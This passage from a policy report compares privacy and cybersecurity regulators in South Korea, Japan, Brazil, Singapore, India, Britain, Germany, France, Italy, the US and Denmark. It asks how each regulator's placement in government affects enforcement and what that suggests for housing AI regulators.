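In noyb's figures, the share of cases ending in a fine is more than 200 times as high in Slovakia as in the Netherlands. Some of that gap comes from differences in what authorities record as a case, and some from the kinds of companies they supervise. Even so, authorities with a legal guarantee of independence clearly differ in how much they enforce. A law that gives an AI regulator only a fixed term and freedom from instructions leaves most of what determines its behaviour undecided.

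Independence may still affect enforcement, but comparing EU data-protection authorities cannot show whether it does, because the law forbids moving any of them into an industry ministry. If they were all moved, they might all enforce less, and the differences between them might stay just as large. Evidence on such moves has to come from elsewhere, including Asia and Latin America, where governments have had more freedom in placing privacy authorities.

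The AI Act may eventually provide a better test, because it lets each government choose where to house its regulator. The privacy figures suggest reading the results cautiously. Data-protection authorities differ this much despite having nearly the same legal independence, so if a ministry-based AI regulator issued half as many fines as an independent one in the next country, that would be very weak evidence about the effect of ministries.

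## What happened when privacy enforcement changed hands

Several governments outside the EU have moved privacy enforcement between government bodies in the past decade. The courts and most of the companies stay the same after such a move, but the law and the budget often change. South Korea has published enough dated figures to separate some of these changes. Japan, Brazil, Singapore and India have thinner records, but their regulators ended up in very different parts of government.

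### South Korea: one agency takes over from two regulators

Before August 2020, South Korea's interior ministry supervised how public bodies and offline businesses handled personal data. The Korea Communications Commission (KCC), which regulates broadcasting and telecoms, supervised online businesses. *An Analysis of the Publication of Administrative Penalties* (Jeon, Noh and Rhee, 2022) explains that a Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) already existed but only deliberated and passed resolutions. On 5 August 2020 the PIPC became a central agency under the prime minister and took over enforcement from the ministry and the KCC, while the financial regulator kept control of credit data. The agency started with 154 authorised posts and its own say over organisation, staff and budget, according to *Personal Information Protection Commission to Launch as Ministerial-Level Central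 Administrative Agency* (Kim).

The Korean move shows what happened when an agency that deals only with privacy replaced two regulators that had many other jobs. Helping technology companies was not the main mission of either old regulator, so the move can't directly show whether a regulator becomes stricter after leaving a body that promotes the industry.

The government created the agency partly to win the European Commission's approval, Lee (2020) reported in *Companies to face enhanced privacy enforcement in South Korea in 2021*. The Commission lets personal data flow freely to countries whose protection it considers adequate, and it expects them to have an independent supervisor. A government seeking this approval also has reason to want visible enforcement, so the selection problem arises again. But the EU granted its approval in December 2021, nine months before Korea's first very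 large fines, so the wish to obtain it does not explain them.

The agency's first-year fines overstate how much it did, because nearly all the money came from one case it inherited. Jo, in *Personal Information Commission, 106 Sanctions in First Year Since Launch*, counted 106 decisions, including 12 fines worth 6.97 billion won. A single fine of 6.7 billion won (about $6 million) on Facebook made up 96 per cent of that total, and the other 11 averaged about 25 million won. The KCC had opened the Facebook case in March 2018, according to Chambers' *Personal Information Protection Commission concludes that Facebook furnished personal data*, and the new agency calculated the fine under the old law. In all, the agency took over 337 investigations from the two old regulators.

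The table shows later fines alongside changes in law and resources. The yearly totals come from Chung, Han and colleagues (2025) in *Data Protection and Privacy 2025*, Chambers' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026* (2026) and, for 2025, The Asia Business Daily's *Personal Information Leaks Surge 46% Last Year... Fines Soar 2.7 Times* (2026). They cover fines based on a company's revenue. Korean law also has small fixed penalties, which add little to the total.

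| Year | Fines (billion won) | Largest fine (billion won) | Changes in law or resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2.9, apparently without Facebook | Facebook, 6.7 | Agency starts on 5 August |
| 2021 | 9.1 | Facebook, 6.4 | Budget of about 37 billion won |
| 2022 | 102.5 | Google, 69.2 | Budget of 49.7 billion won |
| 2023 | 23.3 | LG Uplus, 6.8 | In September, the ceiling rises from 3% of related revenue to 3% of total revenue, minus sales that the company proves unrelated |
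| 2024 | 61.1 | Meta, 21.6 | No major change |
| 2025 | 167.7 | SK Telecom, 134.8 | Extra investigators and a prevention unit in December |
| 2026 | At least 689 by July | Coupang, 624.7 | Budget of 72.9 billion won; higher revenue base from 19 May; ceiling of 10% for the worst cases from 11 September |

### The jump of 2022

In September 2022 the PIPC fined Google 69.2 billion won and Meta 30.9 billion won for using people's online behaviour to target advertising without valid consent. Together they were fined about 15 times as much as Facebook was in 2020. The maximum fine was still 3 per cent of the revenue related to the violation, so a change in the law cannot explain the increase. This is the best evidence that the new agency was tougher than the old regulators.

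This evidence is not conclusive. The agency's budget had just risen by 35 per cent (Koo, 2021, *Personal Information Protection Commission to Increase Next Year's Budget by 35%*). The case was also the first of its kind in Korea and concerned two companies with very large advertising revenue. The KCC might have brought it too. Lawyers at the Korean firm Bae, Kim & Lee, writing for Chambers about the Facebook decision, described the KCC's stance towards foreign companies as "relatively aggressive".

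Court cases also suggest that the KCC was a strict enforcer. It fined the shopping site Interpark 4.48 billion won after hackers stole the data of about 10.3 million people in 2016, and the Supreme Court upheld the fine, according to Choi's *Supreme Court Rules "Interpark's Fine for Customer Personal Data Leak is Justified*. In other cases the KCC went further than the courts allowed. The new agency took over defending a fine of about 1.8 billion won against another shopping site, Wemakeprice, and lost its final appeal in the Supreme Court of Korea's *2022두68923 시정명령 등 처분 취소청구의 소* (2023).

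The new agency's own large fines have held up so far. Google and Meta sued in February 2023, and a Seoul court dismissed their claims in January 2025, according to KIDI (2025), an insurance research institute. But the agency had very little money to fight the case, and a regulator that can't pay its lawyers has a reason to settle, wherever it sits in government. Its whole litigation budget in 2023 was 200 million won, roughly $150,000, and The Asia Business Daily's *Personal Information Commission Facing Google and Meta* quoted its chairman as saying that it had spent 180 million by August. For 2027 the agency wants 1.6 billion won to support litigation, according to Money Today's *Personal Information Protection Commission's budget for next year* (2026).

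### Ordinary data leaks

A few famous cases dominate the yearly totals, so routine leaks are better examined separately. *13 Million Personal Data Breaches This Year* (Yoon, 2020) gives fines and penalties of about 8.5 billion won for leaks between 2017 and July 2020, or 2.4 billion a year. From August 2020 to the autumn of 2024, the new agency imposed 25.7 billion won in fines, or about 6 billion a year, for leaks caused by hacking, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Personal Information Protection Commission Imposes 25.7 Billion KRW Fine Over 4 Years*.

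Two fines, on the telecoms company LG Uplus and the screen-golf company Golfzon, account for 14.3 billion won of it. Without them, the agency imposed about 2.7 billion a year, hardly more than before the move. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agency, because the older figure still includes its largest fines and also covers leaks unrelated to hacking. The newer figure also appears to omit a 15.1 billion won fine on the messaging company Kakao. Even so, the move does not seem to have changed the treatment of ordinary leaks nearly as much as the totals suggest.

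The number of decisions grew from 106 in the first year to 227 in 2025, and the share that included a revenue-based fine rose from 11 to 18 per cent. Companies and public bodies also filed 447 leak reports in 2025, up from 307 a year earlier. The agency had only about 150 staff in 2021, when its chairman said it needed more investigators. MLex's *South Korea regulator creates privacy-incident prevention unit, expands investigator ranks* (2025) reported that it gained some in December 2025, along with a seven-member division for preventive checks. These additions came too late to affect the SK Telecom fine.

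### Bigger companies and a higher ceiling

The 2023 amendment changed how the agency calculates fines. It now starts from a company's total revenue, and the company has to prove which sales had nothing to do with the violation. Chambers' guide links this shift in the burden of proof to the growth in fines. But fines also depend heavily on which company suffers a breach:

| Company | Regulator and year | People affected | Fine (billion won) | Won per person |
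|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpark | KCC, 2016 | 10.3 million | 4.48 | 430 |
| LG Uplus | PIPC, 2023 | 290,000 | 6.8 | 23,400 |
| Golfzon | PIPC, 2024 | 2.21 million | 7.5 | 3,400 |
| SK Telecom | PIPC, 2025 | 23 million | 134.8 | 5,900 |
| Coupang | PIPC, 2026 | 33 million | 624.7 | 18,900 |

The same ceiling applied to Interpark and LG Uplus, yet LG Uplus paid more than 50 times as much per person. Stricter enforcement may explain some of the difference, but a national telecoms company has much more revenue than a shopping site. SK Telecom's fine made up 80 per cent of the 2025 total. The other 39 fines that year came to 33 billion won, well below the total for 2024.

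In June 2026, the PIPC fined Coupang, a shopping company whose parent is listed in the United States, the equivalent of about $409 million, the largest fine so far. It found that weak controls had allowed a former employee to forge access tokens and reach customers' data. Lee (2026), in *Coupang's record privacy fine sparks proportionality debate, investment concerns*, quotes a business professor who called the fine "somewhat excessive" and expected it to reduce the company's investment. Lee contrasts the fine with one of 1.2 billion won on Duo, a matchmaking company that had leaked the religion and marital history of some 427,000 members. Duo's customers arguably suffered a worse intrusion, but Duo has far less revenue.

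Coupang said it would challenge the fine in court, and Lee (2026), in *Coupang pledges legal action against record $409 mil. fine*, expected a backlash from Washington. An agency that cared mainly about avoiding trouble for its government would probably have imposed a smaller fine. In July the agency also fined the telecoms company KT 53.9 billion won over a breach that affected fewer than 17,000 users (*KT fined $37.4 mil. over data leak via illegal base stations*, The Korea Times, 2026), and it fined TikTok 10.3 billion won.

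The toughest rules played no part in these fines, because they came later or did not apply. A decree of May 2026 bases fines on the previous year's revenue if that is higher than the three-year average, and restricts discounts for serious violations. It covers only later violations, so it did not apply to the Coupang and KT cases, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Stronger Fines for Personal Data Leaks Start Tomorrow... Higher Sales Standards Applied*. Since 11 September the ceiling has been 10 per cent of revenue where a company acted intentionally or with gross negligence and either repeated a violation within three years or harmed at least 10 million people, according to a summary by the law firm Shin & Kim, *개인정보보호위원회, 「예방 중심 개인정보 관리체계 전환 계획」 발표* (2026). Because these rules could raise fines on their own, a further rise from 2027 would be weak evidence about the effect of the agency's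 place in government.

### Fining the government

The move is more likely to have caused the penalties on public bodies. The interior ministry, which is also responsible for local government, supervised public bodies' use of data until 2020. In September 2021 the new agency penalised three local governments and two education offices. Jeon and colleagues describe these as the first such penalties since parliament passed the privacy law in 2011. The five penalties totalled only about 29 million won.

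In May 2026 the agency went further and fined the interior ministry itself 273 million won over leaks from a government website, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Government24 Personal Data Leak Caused by Negligence*. A unit inside the ministry seems unlikely to have done that. Three months later the agency fined the National Center for the Rights of the Child 863 million won, the largest fine on any public body so far, for leaking more than 1.17 million records of missing children and adoptees, according to Financial News' *NCRC Hit With Heavy Penalty for Leaking 1.17 Million Records* (2026).

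Placement isn't the only possible explanation here either. Koo's *Personal Information Protection Commission Sanctions 19 Public Institutions* reports that members of parliament had raised concerns about public bodies' handling of data in 2020. Those concerns might have pushed the ministry to act too. Still, the change fits the theory unusually well, because the ministry had a reason to spare local governments and itself, and the penalties began soon after it lost responsibility for enforcement. A harder case may follow. *한전 이어 우체국까지…개인정보 유출 '매출 10% 과징금' 시대 법적 쟁점은* (유, 2026) reports that large leaks at the state power company and the online post office came to light in November 2026. The postal service belongs to the Ministry of Science and ICT, which also enforces the country's AI law.

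The PIPC also promotes data use. The laws that created the agency made it easier to use data stripped of direct identifiers. At the agency's first anniversary, its chairman listed the growth in combined data sets, from 30 the year before to 105 by July 2021, among its achievements (Koo, *1st Anniversary Press Conference of the Personal Information Protection Commission*). The agency runs a regulatory sandbox and funds research. It also welcomed an August 2026 amendment that allows the use of personal data for AI development in the public interest, with the agency's approval (PIPC, *The PIPA Amendment Bill for AI Development Passed at the National Assembly*, 2026).

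The PIPC's fines grew enormously while it was also encouraging the use of data. That counts against the claim that any duty to promote an industry makes a regulator lenient. But encouraging the use of data in general is a milder mandate than helping particular companies grow, and the PIPC does not depend on Coupang's success as an industry ministry might.

### Japan: independence without fines

Japan moved privacy enforcement to a single agency before South Korea did. Until 2017, each ministry enforced the privacy law in the sectors it oversaw, so the economy and industry ministry dealt with much of ordinary business. In May 2017, Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission, an independent body created the year before, took over these powers. Unlike the South Korean change, this one took enforcement away from ministries that promoted the companies they supervised.

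But the new commission could not impose administrative fines. It could give guidance, issue a formal recommendation and, if a company ignored that, issue an order. Only someone who disobeyed an order risked punishment, which a criminal court had to impose. Since December 2020 the maximum fine has been 100 million yen (less than $1 million) for a company and 1 million yen for an individual.

The commission's best-known cases therefore ended in recommendations or orders. In August 2019 it issued a recommendation to Recruit Career, a recruitment company that had sold employers predictions of how likely individual students were to turn down a job offer. In July 2020 it ordered two websites to stop publishing the names and addresses of bankrupt people. It later referred the operator of a similar site to the police for ignoring an order. In March 2024 it issued a recommendation to LY Corporation,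 which runs the messaging service LINE, after a large data leak.

The industry ministry had used the same tool before the move, issuing a recommendation in 2014 to the education company Benesse after a contractor's employee sold the data of tens of millions of customers, many of them children. A Japanese company that leaked millions of records faced much the same formal consequence under the independent commission as under the ministry. The commission's willingness to issue orders suggests somewhat firmer enforcement, though those orders went to small website operators, not large companies.

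Money may have mattered too. The commission's budget for fiscal 2026 is 3.57 billion yen, or $22.9 million, according to MLex's *Japan's data privacy watchdog to see slight headcount, budget jumps* (2025). That is less than half the Korean agency's budget, though Japan has more than twice Korea's population. In the period described above, the commission also had no power to impose administrative surcharges for privacy violations. In January 2026 it published a plan to reform the law that included Japan's first such surcharges, aimed at businesses that profit from serious misuse of data.

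### Brazil: from the presidency to an agency

A provisional measure created Brazil's data-protection authority, the ANPD, inside the president's office in December 2018. Its first five directors took office in November 2020. President Jair Bolsonaro nominated all five, three of whom had military backgrounds, and the Senate approved them for fixed terms. Those terms gave the directors some protection, but the authority relied on the presidency for money and staff.

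| Date | Change | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| November 2020 | Directors take office, inside the presidency | None possible; the penalties in the law are not yet in force |
| August 2021 | Power to impose penalties takes effect | No fines |
| June 2022 | Administrative and financial autonomy, which Congress confirms in October | No fines |
| February 2023 | Authority publishes its method for calculating fines | Pending cases can now end in fines |
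| July 2023 | None | First fine: 14,400 reais, about $3,000 |
| September 2025 | Status of a regulatory agency, with new duties to protect children online | Too recent to judge |

The first fine came a year after the authority gained autonomy, but this timing doesn't show that autonomy led to enforcement. Brazilian law required the authority to publish its method before fining anyone, so the missing rule is enough to explain the delay. A better-staffed body might have written the rule sooner, in which case placement mattered through its effect on resources.

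The authority issued its first fine to Telekall, a very small company that had offered lists of WhatsApp contacts for election campaigns. The fine was low because Brazilian law limits fines to 2 per cent of a company's revenue in the country, with a maximum of 50 million reais per violation. For at least two years, Telekall seems to have been the only company the authority had fined. The authority could not fine public bodies, but it issued warnings to several and required the national social security institute to publicise its own violation. It also issued orders, including one in 2024 that stopped Meta from training AI on Brazilian users' posts.

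### Singapore and India: close to the promoters

Singapore moved its regulator in the opposite direction from Japan. Its Personal Data Protection Commission started work in 2013, and in October 2016 the government made it part of the Infocomm Media Development Authority, which both develops and regulates the technology and media industries. If being close to an agency that promotes industry prevented enforcement, fines should have stopped after the move.

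Fines grew after the merger. In the commission's first published decisions, six months before the merger, the largest fine was S$50,000, imposed on the karaoke chain K Box. In January 2019 it fined the public health sector's technology company S$750,000 and the hospital group SingHealth S$250,000, after attackers had stolen the data of 1.5 million patients. The maximum fine was S$1 million throughout. But almost any regulator would have acted in this case, because it was the worst data breach in Singapore's history, the prime minister was among the victims, and a public inquiry had already described the failings. The case also didn't require the commission to punish a technology company that its parent body wanted to see grow.

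Its use of a later, much stronger power is more revealing. Since October 2022 it has been able to fine larger organisations up to 10 per cent of their annual turnover in Singapore. In October 2025 it fined Marina Bay Sands, a casino resort with a yearly turnover of several billion dollars, S$315,000 for a breach that affected about 665,000 customers. The fine was less than 0.01 per cent of the resort's turnover. Coupang's fine was roughly 2 per cent of its average yearly sales, and Korea caps such fines at 3 per cent. Coupang's breach affected fifty times as many people, but as a share of turnover its fine was far more than fifty times as large.

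India has placed its privacy regulator close to its digital ministry, which also runs the national programme for promoting AI. The privacy law of August 2023 provides for a Data Protection Board that can impose penalties of up to 2.5 billion rupees (nearly $30 million). The central government appoints the Board's members to renewable terms of only two years. The Board can open a case only after a complaint, a breach report, a reference from a government or an instruction from a court.

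The ministry issued the detailed rules only in November 2025 and gave companies 18 months before most duties apply. The Board has had almost nothing to enforce, so its lack of fines is not evidence of leniency. The long delay matters more, because the government chose it and it would have protected companies from even the most independent regulator.

### How much to credit the move

| Country | Move | Power to fine | Budget and staff | Enforcement |
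|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 2020: two regulators to one central agency | 3% of related revenue; 3% of total from 2023; up to 10% from September 2026 | Budget roughly doubled from 2021 to 2026 | Much larger fines from 2022; first penalties on local governments in 2021 |
| Japan | 2017: sector ministries to an independent commission | None; courts can punish disobedience to orders | 3.57 billion yen in fiscal 2026 | Guidance, recommendations and a few orders |
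| Brazil | 2022: presidency to an autonomous body; 2025: agency | 2% of Brazilian revenue, at most 50 million reais per violation | Own budget since gaining autonomy | First fine in 2023, very small; warnings and orders |
| Singapore | 2016: commission to part of an industry promoter | S$1 million; up to 10% of local turnover from 2022 | Within the parent authority | Regular fines, small relative to the ceiling |
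| India | New board under the digital ministry's law | 2.5 billion rupees | Government grant | Most duties not yet in force |

Japan and Singapore make the most useful comparison. Japan took enforcement away from ministries that promote industry and then issued few penalties, while Singapore put its regulator inside a body that promotes industry and fined companies regularly. The obvious reason is that Singapore's commission could fine companies and Japan's couldn't. Giving a regulator the power to fine would probably increase enforcement more than moving it.

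When setting fines, however, Singapore's commission has used only a small fraction of its strongest power against a large company, while the Korean agency has used much of what its law allowed. A promotional host that allowed enforcement but kept it mild could explain this difference, but so could a preference in Singapore for light penalties. A single recent fine is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

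In South Korea, the move was probably the main reason for the penalties on public bodies and one reason for the Google and Meta fines. It probably contributed much less to the record fines of 2025 and 2026, because by then the law had changed and some of the country's largest companies had suffered enormous breaches. The case also suggests that a reorganisation is hard to judge early. The first fines that clearly differed from past enforcement came two years after the move. After one year, the agency had only one large case, which its predecessor had started.

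## Comparisons of cybersecurity agencies

Privacy regulators can do most of their work with complaints and company documents. Cybersecurity agencies also need experts who could earn more elsewhere and secret intelligence about attackers, and AI safety bodies need much the same. Both depend on companies for early information, because a company usually learns of a break-in, or of what its new model can do, before any official does. Governments also have to choose whether to put each kind of body in a civilian ministry, which companies may trust more, or in a security service, which knows more about attackers.

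Cybersecurity agencies are a limited guide to AI oversight because cybersecurity law mostly covers companies that attackers might harm, such as power suppliers and hospitals. An AI developer is more like a software maker, whose product creates risks for other people. An agency's leniency toward a hacked water company is therefore weaker evidence about AI enforcement than its treatment of a software maker like Microsoft.

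### Five agencies and their powers

The five agencies below show how differently governments combine placement under a security body with the power to punish. None belongs to an industry ministry, so comparing them can't show whether placement there weakens enforcement.

| Agency | Host | Powers over companies | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain: National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) | GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency | None; sector regulators can issue orders and fines | Advice and published criticism; the regulators hardly enforced the rules in 2021–24 |
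| Germany: BSI, the information security office | Interior ministry | Orders; fines of up to €10 million or 2% of turnover | Orders and public warnings; no fine under the 2025 law seems to be public |
| France: ANSSI | Prime minister, through the defence and security secretariat | Security rules, inspections and some technical orders; courts can fine | Mostly advice and confidential audits |
| Italy: National Cybersecurity Agency | Prime minister | Inspections, orders and fines, with the same ceiling as in Germany | Main security duties began only in October 2026 |
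| US: Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Department of Homeland Security | Subpoenas in limited cases; no general power to fine | Frequent orders to federal agencies, not to companies |

When Britain adopted EU rules on network security in 2018, it chose not to make its expert agency, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a regulator, so that companies could treat it as a "friend" in a crisis, according to the law firm Linklaters. Existing bodies in each sector enforce the rules instead. The energy regulator Ofgem shares responsibility for gas and electricity, the environment ministry oversees water suppliers, and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) covers cloud services and online marketplaces. The maximum fine is £17 million.

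Linklaters sent these regulators freedom of information requests and found no meaningful enforcement between 2021 and 2024. Some resisted answering, partly on national security grounds, and the Information Commissioner had to order disclosure. The health ministry held no information about serious incidents, although cyberattacks hit English hospitals in those years.

Ofgem is an independent regulator and the environment ministry answers directly to a politician, yet neither stood out for enforcing the same rules strictly. A shared trait probably mattered more than where each sits in government. Linklaters suggests that sector regulators have many other priorities and may lack the confidence to take on such technical cases. It sees the same risk in EU countries that have divided responsibility for the AI Act among many regulators.

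The ICO's record supports the view that the host is not the main explanation. Over the same four years, it issued three fines totalling about £4.5 million for security failures under privacy law. Three such fines in 2020 alone had totalled almost £40 million. A leak of personal data has victims who can complain, while few outsiders notice weak security at a power station before an attack. Biber's theory of neglected tasks predicts this difference.

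Linklaters argues that the lack of enforcement may be good, because an investigation distracts a company during an attack and makes it less open with officials. Linklaters is a law firm whose likely clients include companies that want to avoid investigations, but its point about openness is plausible. However, that point supports separating the agencies that help companies from those that punish them, which Britain had already done. TLT's *The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* (2026) reports that the NCSC counted 204 nationally significant incidents in one year, up from 89 the year before. The problem was growing, but the rise doesn't show that fines would have prevented it.

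A bill before Parliament would raise the maximum fine to £17 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. ComplianceHub.Wiki (2026) predicted that the bill would become law in late 2026 and have most of its effect from around 2028.

The NCSC has publicly criticised a large company despite having no formal powers. Its chief chaired the board that oversaw a British laboratory for testing equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, and in 2019 the board reported serious and systematic defects in Huawei's engineering. Huawei paid for the laboratory and gave it access to source code, an arrangement many AI safety institutes would like to have. But Huawei was a foreign company that Britain's closest ally wanted out of British networks, so the report doesn't show how the NCSC would treat a British company that the government favoured.

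Germany's BSI both advises companies and punishes them. Its widest powers come from the law that implemented NIS2, the EU's second network security directive, in December 2025. The law covers about 29,500 companies, according to Compliance Kit, a software vendor. BSI had already ordered the larger internet providers in December 2024 to redirect traffic from some 30,000 devices that criminals had infected before sale. In March 2022, weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, it warned the public against antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky, and German courts upheld the warning.

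ANSSI is a defensive agency, and France leaves espionage to other services. Since 2013 ANSSI has been able to impose security rules on operators that the government considers vital, but only a criminal court could fine an operator for ignoring them. A bill that the French Senate passed in March 2025 would let a separate sanctions commission impose fines under NIS2. ANSSI's staff could then inspect and advise without deciding penalties.

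Italy's agency, which also enforces the AI Act, is the closest of the five to a regulator with a promotional mandate. It can fine companies, but it also has a duty to develop the Italian cybersecurity industry. The prime minister appoints its director and can dismiss them. The agency will be worth studying once it has a few years of decisions under NIS2.

CISA can order civilian federal agencies to fix their systems, and in early 2024 it gave them 48 hours to disconnect certain products made by the software company Ivanti. It can't give private companies such orders. It could fine chemical plants for poor security until July 2023, when Congress let that authority lapse. Other bodies regulate companies' security, including the Transportation Security Administration for pipelines and the Federal Trade Commission for firms that mislead their customers.

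Being part of a large security department has not protected CISA much from politics. In November 2020 President Trump dismissed its first director, Chris Krebs, who had rejected claims of election fraud. In the first months of Trump's second term, CISA lost about 1,000 people, nearly a third of its staff (Geller, 2025, *CISA workforce cut by nearly one-third so far*). By June 2026 it was preparing to hire again (DiMolfetta, 2026, *White House cyber office hire triggers leadership changes inside infrastructure security agency*), but that autumn the White House left CISA out of its new AI task force. Experts quoted in *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) feared that the task force would struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA.

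### Why Europe has so little enforcement data

NIS2 could one day provide a better test than the GDPR of whether an authority's placement predicts enforcement. NCSC Ireland's *NIS 2 Enforcement and Penalties* lists the minimum powers that every EU state must give its authorities, including warnings, binding instructions and orders to stop a violation. NIS2 requires these authorities to be operationally independent only from the public bodies they supervise, while the GDPR requires "complete independence". Governments have used this freedom. *National Cyber Security Strategies*, a list from the EU cybersecurity agency ENISA, includes a directorate of the e-government ministry in Bulgaria and the security and intelligence agency in Croatia.

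Data on enforcement results is still missing. The EU does not seem to publish a count of NIS2 fines like the one it has for privacy, and many states adopted the rules late. The European Commission took four of them to court for the delay in July 2026, according to Osborne Clarke's *Cyber security* (2026). Future counts will also need careful interpretation, because authorities have no general duty to supervise companies the directive classes as "important" rather than "essential" unless they learn of a possible violation. A country with few essential companies may therefore have few inspections without being lenient.

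Academic comparisons mostly describe how governments organise the work, so they do not fill the gap. Kamkhaji, Santaniello and Vecchi, in *The institutional grammar of cybersecurity agencies*, note that 25 of the 27 EU states had a cybersecurity agency by 2023 but that nobody had systematically described how these agencies were designed. They use institutional grammar, a method that breaks legal texts into statements of who must, may or must not do what. This can show whether an agency may fine a company, but not how often it does.

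A four-country study from Leiden Security and Global Affairs is a little more informative because it identifies who can impose penalties. The Estonian and Czech cybersecurity centres enforced the rules through fines, while Denmark's centre was part of its foreign intelligence service. The study found no ideal model, and all four governments had changed their arrangements over time. The study focused on coordination and crisis management, so this finding does not show that placement has no effect on enforcement.

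### Flaws that a government wants to keep

The main conflict of interest in cybersecurity is between fixing software flaws and exploiting them, and has little to do with promoting industry. When officials find a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about, they can report it so that the maker fixes it for everyone, or keep it secret and use it to break into the computers of spies, criminals or foreign armies. As long as they keep it secret, anyone else who finds the flaw can use it too.

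The United States and Britain have both published procedures for making this choice. The White House released the American one, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in November 2017. It works as follows:

1. An agency that finds an unknown flaw submits it to a secretariat, which the National Security Agency (NSA) runs.
2. The secretariat informs the other members, who have five working days to say whether they have an interest in it.
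3. If they disagree, a board from ten departments and agencies discusses the flaw. It weighs how widely people use the product, how much damage an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw and how valuable it is for intelligence.
4. The board tries to reach a consensus and otherwise votes. A member who loses can appeal to the National Security Council.
5. If the board keeps the flaw secret, it reconsiders the decision every year.

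The board includes the Commerce, Treasury and Energy departments as well as the CIA and the Pentagon, so agencies that would not use the flaw themselves also vote. But the procedure has exceptions, such as flaws that a foreign partner shared on condition of secrecy. The public also learns little about the results. The government said it disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, ten of which it had considered in earlier years, but did not say how many it kept secret.

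In November 2018, GCHQ published the British procedure for deciding whether to disclose a security flaw. Experts from the intelligence agencies first try to agree on what to do with a flaw. Harder cases go to a GCHQ board that can include other departments, and then to a committee under the head of the NCSC. Officials presume that disclosure is in the national interest, and at least once a year they review each decision to keep a flaw secret. The NCSC, which is responsible for defence, has a stronger formal role than its counterpart in Washington, but it is part of GCHQ, the agency that would exploit the flaw.

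GCHQ sometimes puts cybersecurity ahead of spying. In May 2019, Microsoft credited the NCSC, GCHQ's defensive arm, with reporting BlueKeep, a flaw that let attackers take over older Windows computers remotely and would have been valuable to any spy agency. This one disclosure doesn't show how often GCHQ keeps such flaws secret.

The best-known failure came from the NSA, which had used a Windows flaw for years before hackers stole its tools. The NSA warned Microsoft, which issued a fix in March 2017. Many organisations had not installed the fix two months later, when the WannaCry attack used the flaw and disrupted hospitals across England.

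Whether a flaw is worth keeping secret depends heavily on how soon someone else will find it, and researchers disagree about that. In 2017 Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied a private collection of flaws and estimated that outsiders rediscovered about 5.7 per cent in a year. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris used public records the same year and estimated 15 to 20 per cent. At a constant yearly rate, the chance of rediscovery within five years would be 25 per cent on the lower estimate and 56 to 67 per cent on the higher ones. The estimates may differ partly because a private collection consists of flaws that were hard enough to find to be worth keeping.

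Both estimates predate AI systems that search code for flaws. *Quo iisti CSRB?* (Rosenzweig, 2026) reported that by November 2026 AI was finding enough flaws that some people blamed a series of large outages on the rush to install fixes. If AI speeds up rediscovery, governments should keep fewer flaws secret than these procedures once justified.

An AI safety body within a security ministry or agency could face a similar choice. If its testers found a way around the safeguards of a widely used model, the developer would want to know, but an intelligence service might prefer to use the method on a target. Delaying disclosure to the developer would weaken oversight, but the delay would not show up in the number of fines or published findings.

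### Germany's dispute over BSI

In Germany, the conflict arises inside a single ministry. The interior ministry oversees BSI, but it also oversees the federal police, the criminal police office and the domestic intelligence service, which all use tools that depend on unpatched flaws. Herpig (2020), in *Die „Unabhängigkeit“ des Bundesamtes für Sicherheit in der Informationstechnik*, found that one department of the ministry supervised BSI's work and was also responsible for much of the work that conflicts with it. A department head could therefore settle whether to disclose a flaw, a question that ten agencies debate in Washington. Herpig also noted that Germany had no national procedure for making this decision.

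The suspicion stems from a 2015 report by the news site Netzpolitik.org that BSI had helped the criminal police program spyware. Herpig writes that, on a charitable reading, BSI only made the spyware safer so that criminals could not hijack it. BSI has denied giving other agencies security flaws to use in attacks.

Herpig's argument does not depend on whether BSI did so, because security researchers report flaws voluntarily and may stop if they fear that the police will get their reports. The worry is reasonable, but he gives no figures showing that reports fell. He also cites a survey in which people considered BSI especially competent and honest on IT security but tended to think the opposite of the interior ministry, the police and the intelligence services. BSI had apparently kept its reputation despite being under the interior ministry.

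Herpig discusses several remedies. The ministry could keep the right to check whether BSI obeys the law but lose the right to direct its technical work. The government could also move BSI to another ministry or make it a top-level federal authority. The first option would require the least change, but it would leave BSI's budget and leadership under the ministry's influence. Moving BSI to a digital or economy ministry would separate it from the police but could place it under a ministry that promotes the companies BSI supervises.

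In October 2022 the interior minister, Nancy Faeser, used her ministry's control over BSI's leadership to remove its president, Arne Schönbohm, after a satirical television programme accused him of links to an association with Russian contacts. The ministry's preliminary inquiry found no grounds for disciplinary action. A president with a protected term would have been much harder to remove over such accusations.

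BSI's new role as a regulator has strengthened the case for making it more independent. In a statement to the German parliament on an earlier version of the NIS2 law, the legal institute IGMR argued that BSI should be more independent because of its additional powers. Bitkom (2025), the association of Germany's digital industry, welcomed a draft that gave BSI more professional independence, but noted that the agency would still be subordinate to the interior ministry. It's unusual for an industry to want its future regulator to be more independent, but companies must now report serious incidents to BSI, so they have reason to care who else in the ministry might learn of them. BSI has remained under the interior ministry, even though Germany created a digital ministry in 2025.

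### Denmark moves its centre out of military intelligence

Denmark created its Centre for Cyber Security inside a spy agency, the Defence Intelligence Service, in 2012, but later moved much of its cybersecurity work out of the agency. The defence ministry's own review, *Analyse af forankringen af CFCS' virksomhedsrettede indsats* (2023), gives three reasons for originally placing the centre there: access to intelligence, the service's specialised skills and the wish to avoid building the same capacity twice.

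The review also described the drawbacks. Companies wanted more openness and faster declassification, and several were reluctant to share data with an intelligence service, though most still wanted advice based on intelligence. Telecoms companies said the centre was hard to trust because it both advised and supervised them. The ministry replied that combining the two roles had advantages and that better communication could help.

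Institut for Menneskerettigheder (2019), Denmark's human rights institute, had objected to the centre's host for another reason, warning that only ministry guidance limited what the centre could pass to the intelligence side of the service.

In August 2024 the government created a Ministry for Public Security and Preparedness (*Samfundssikkerhed og Beredskab*), which took over tasks from eight other ministries. According to Behrndtz and Back (2025), the government wanted to better balance each sector's own responsibility with central coordination, and to better protect critical infrastructure. It did not give stricter enforcement as a reason.

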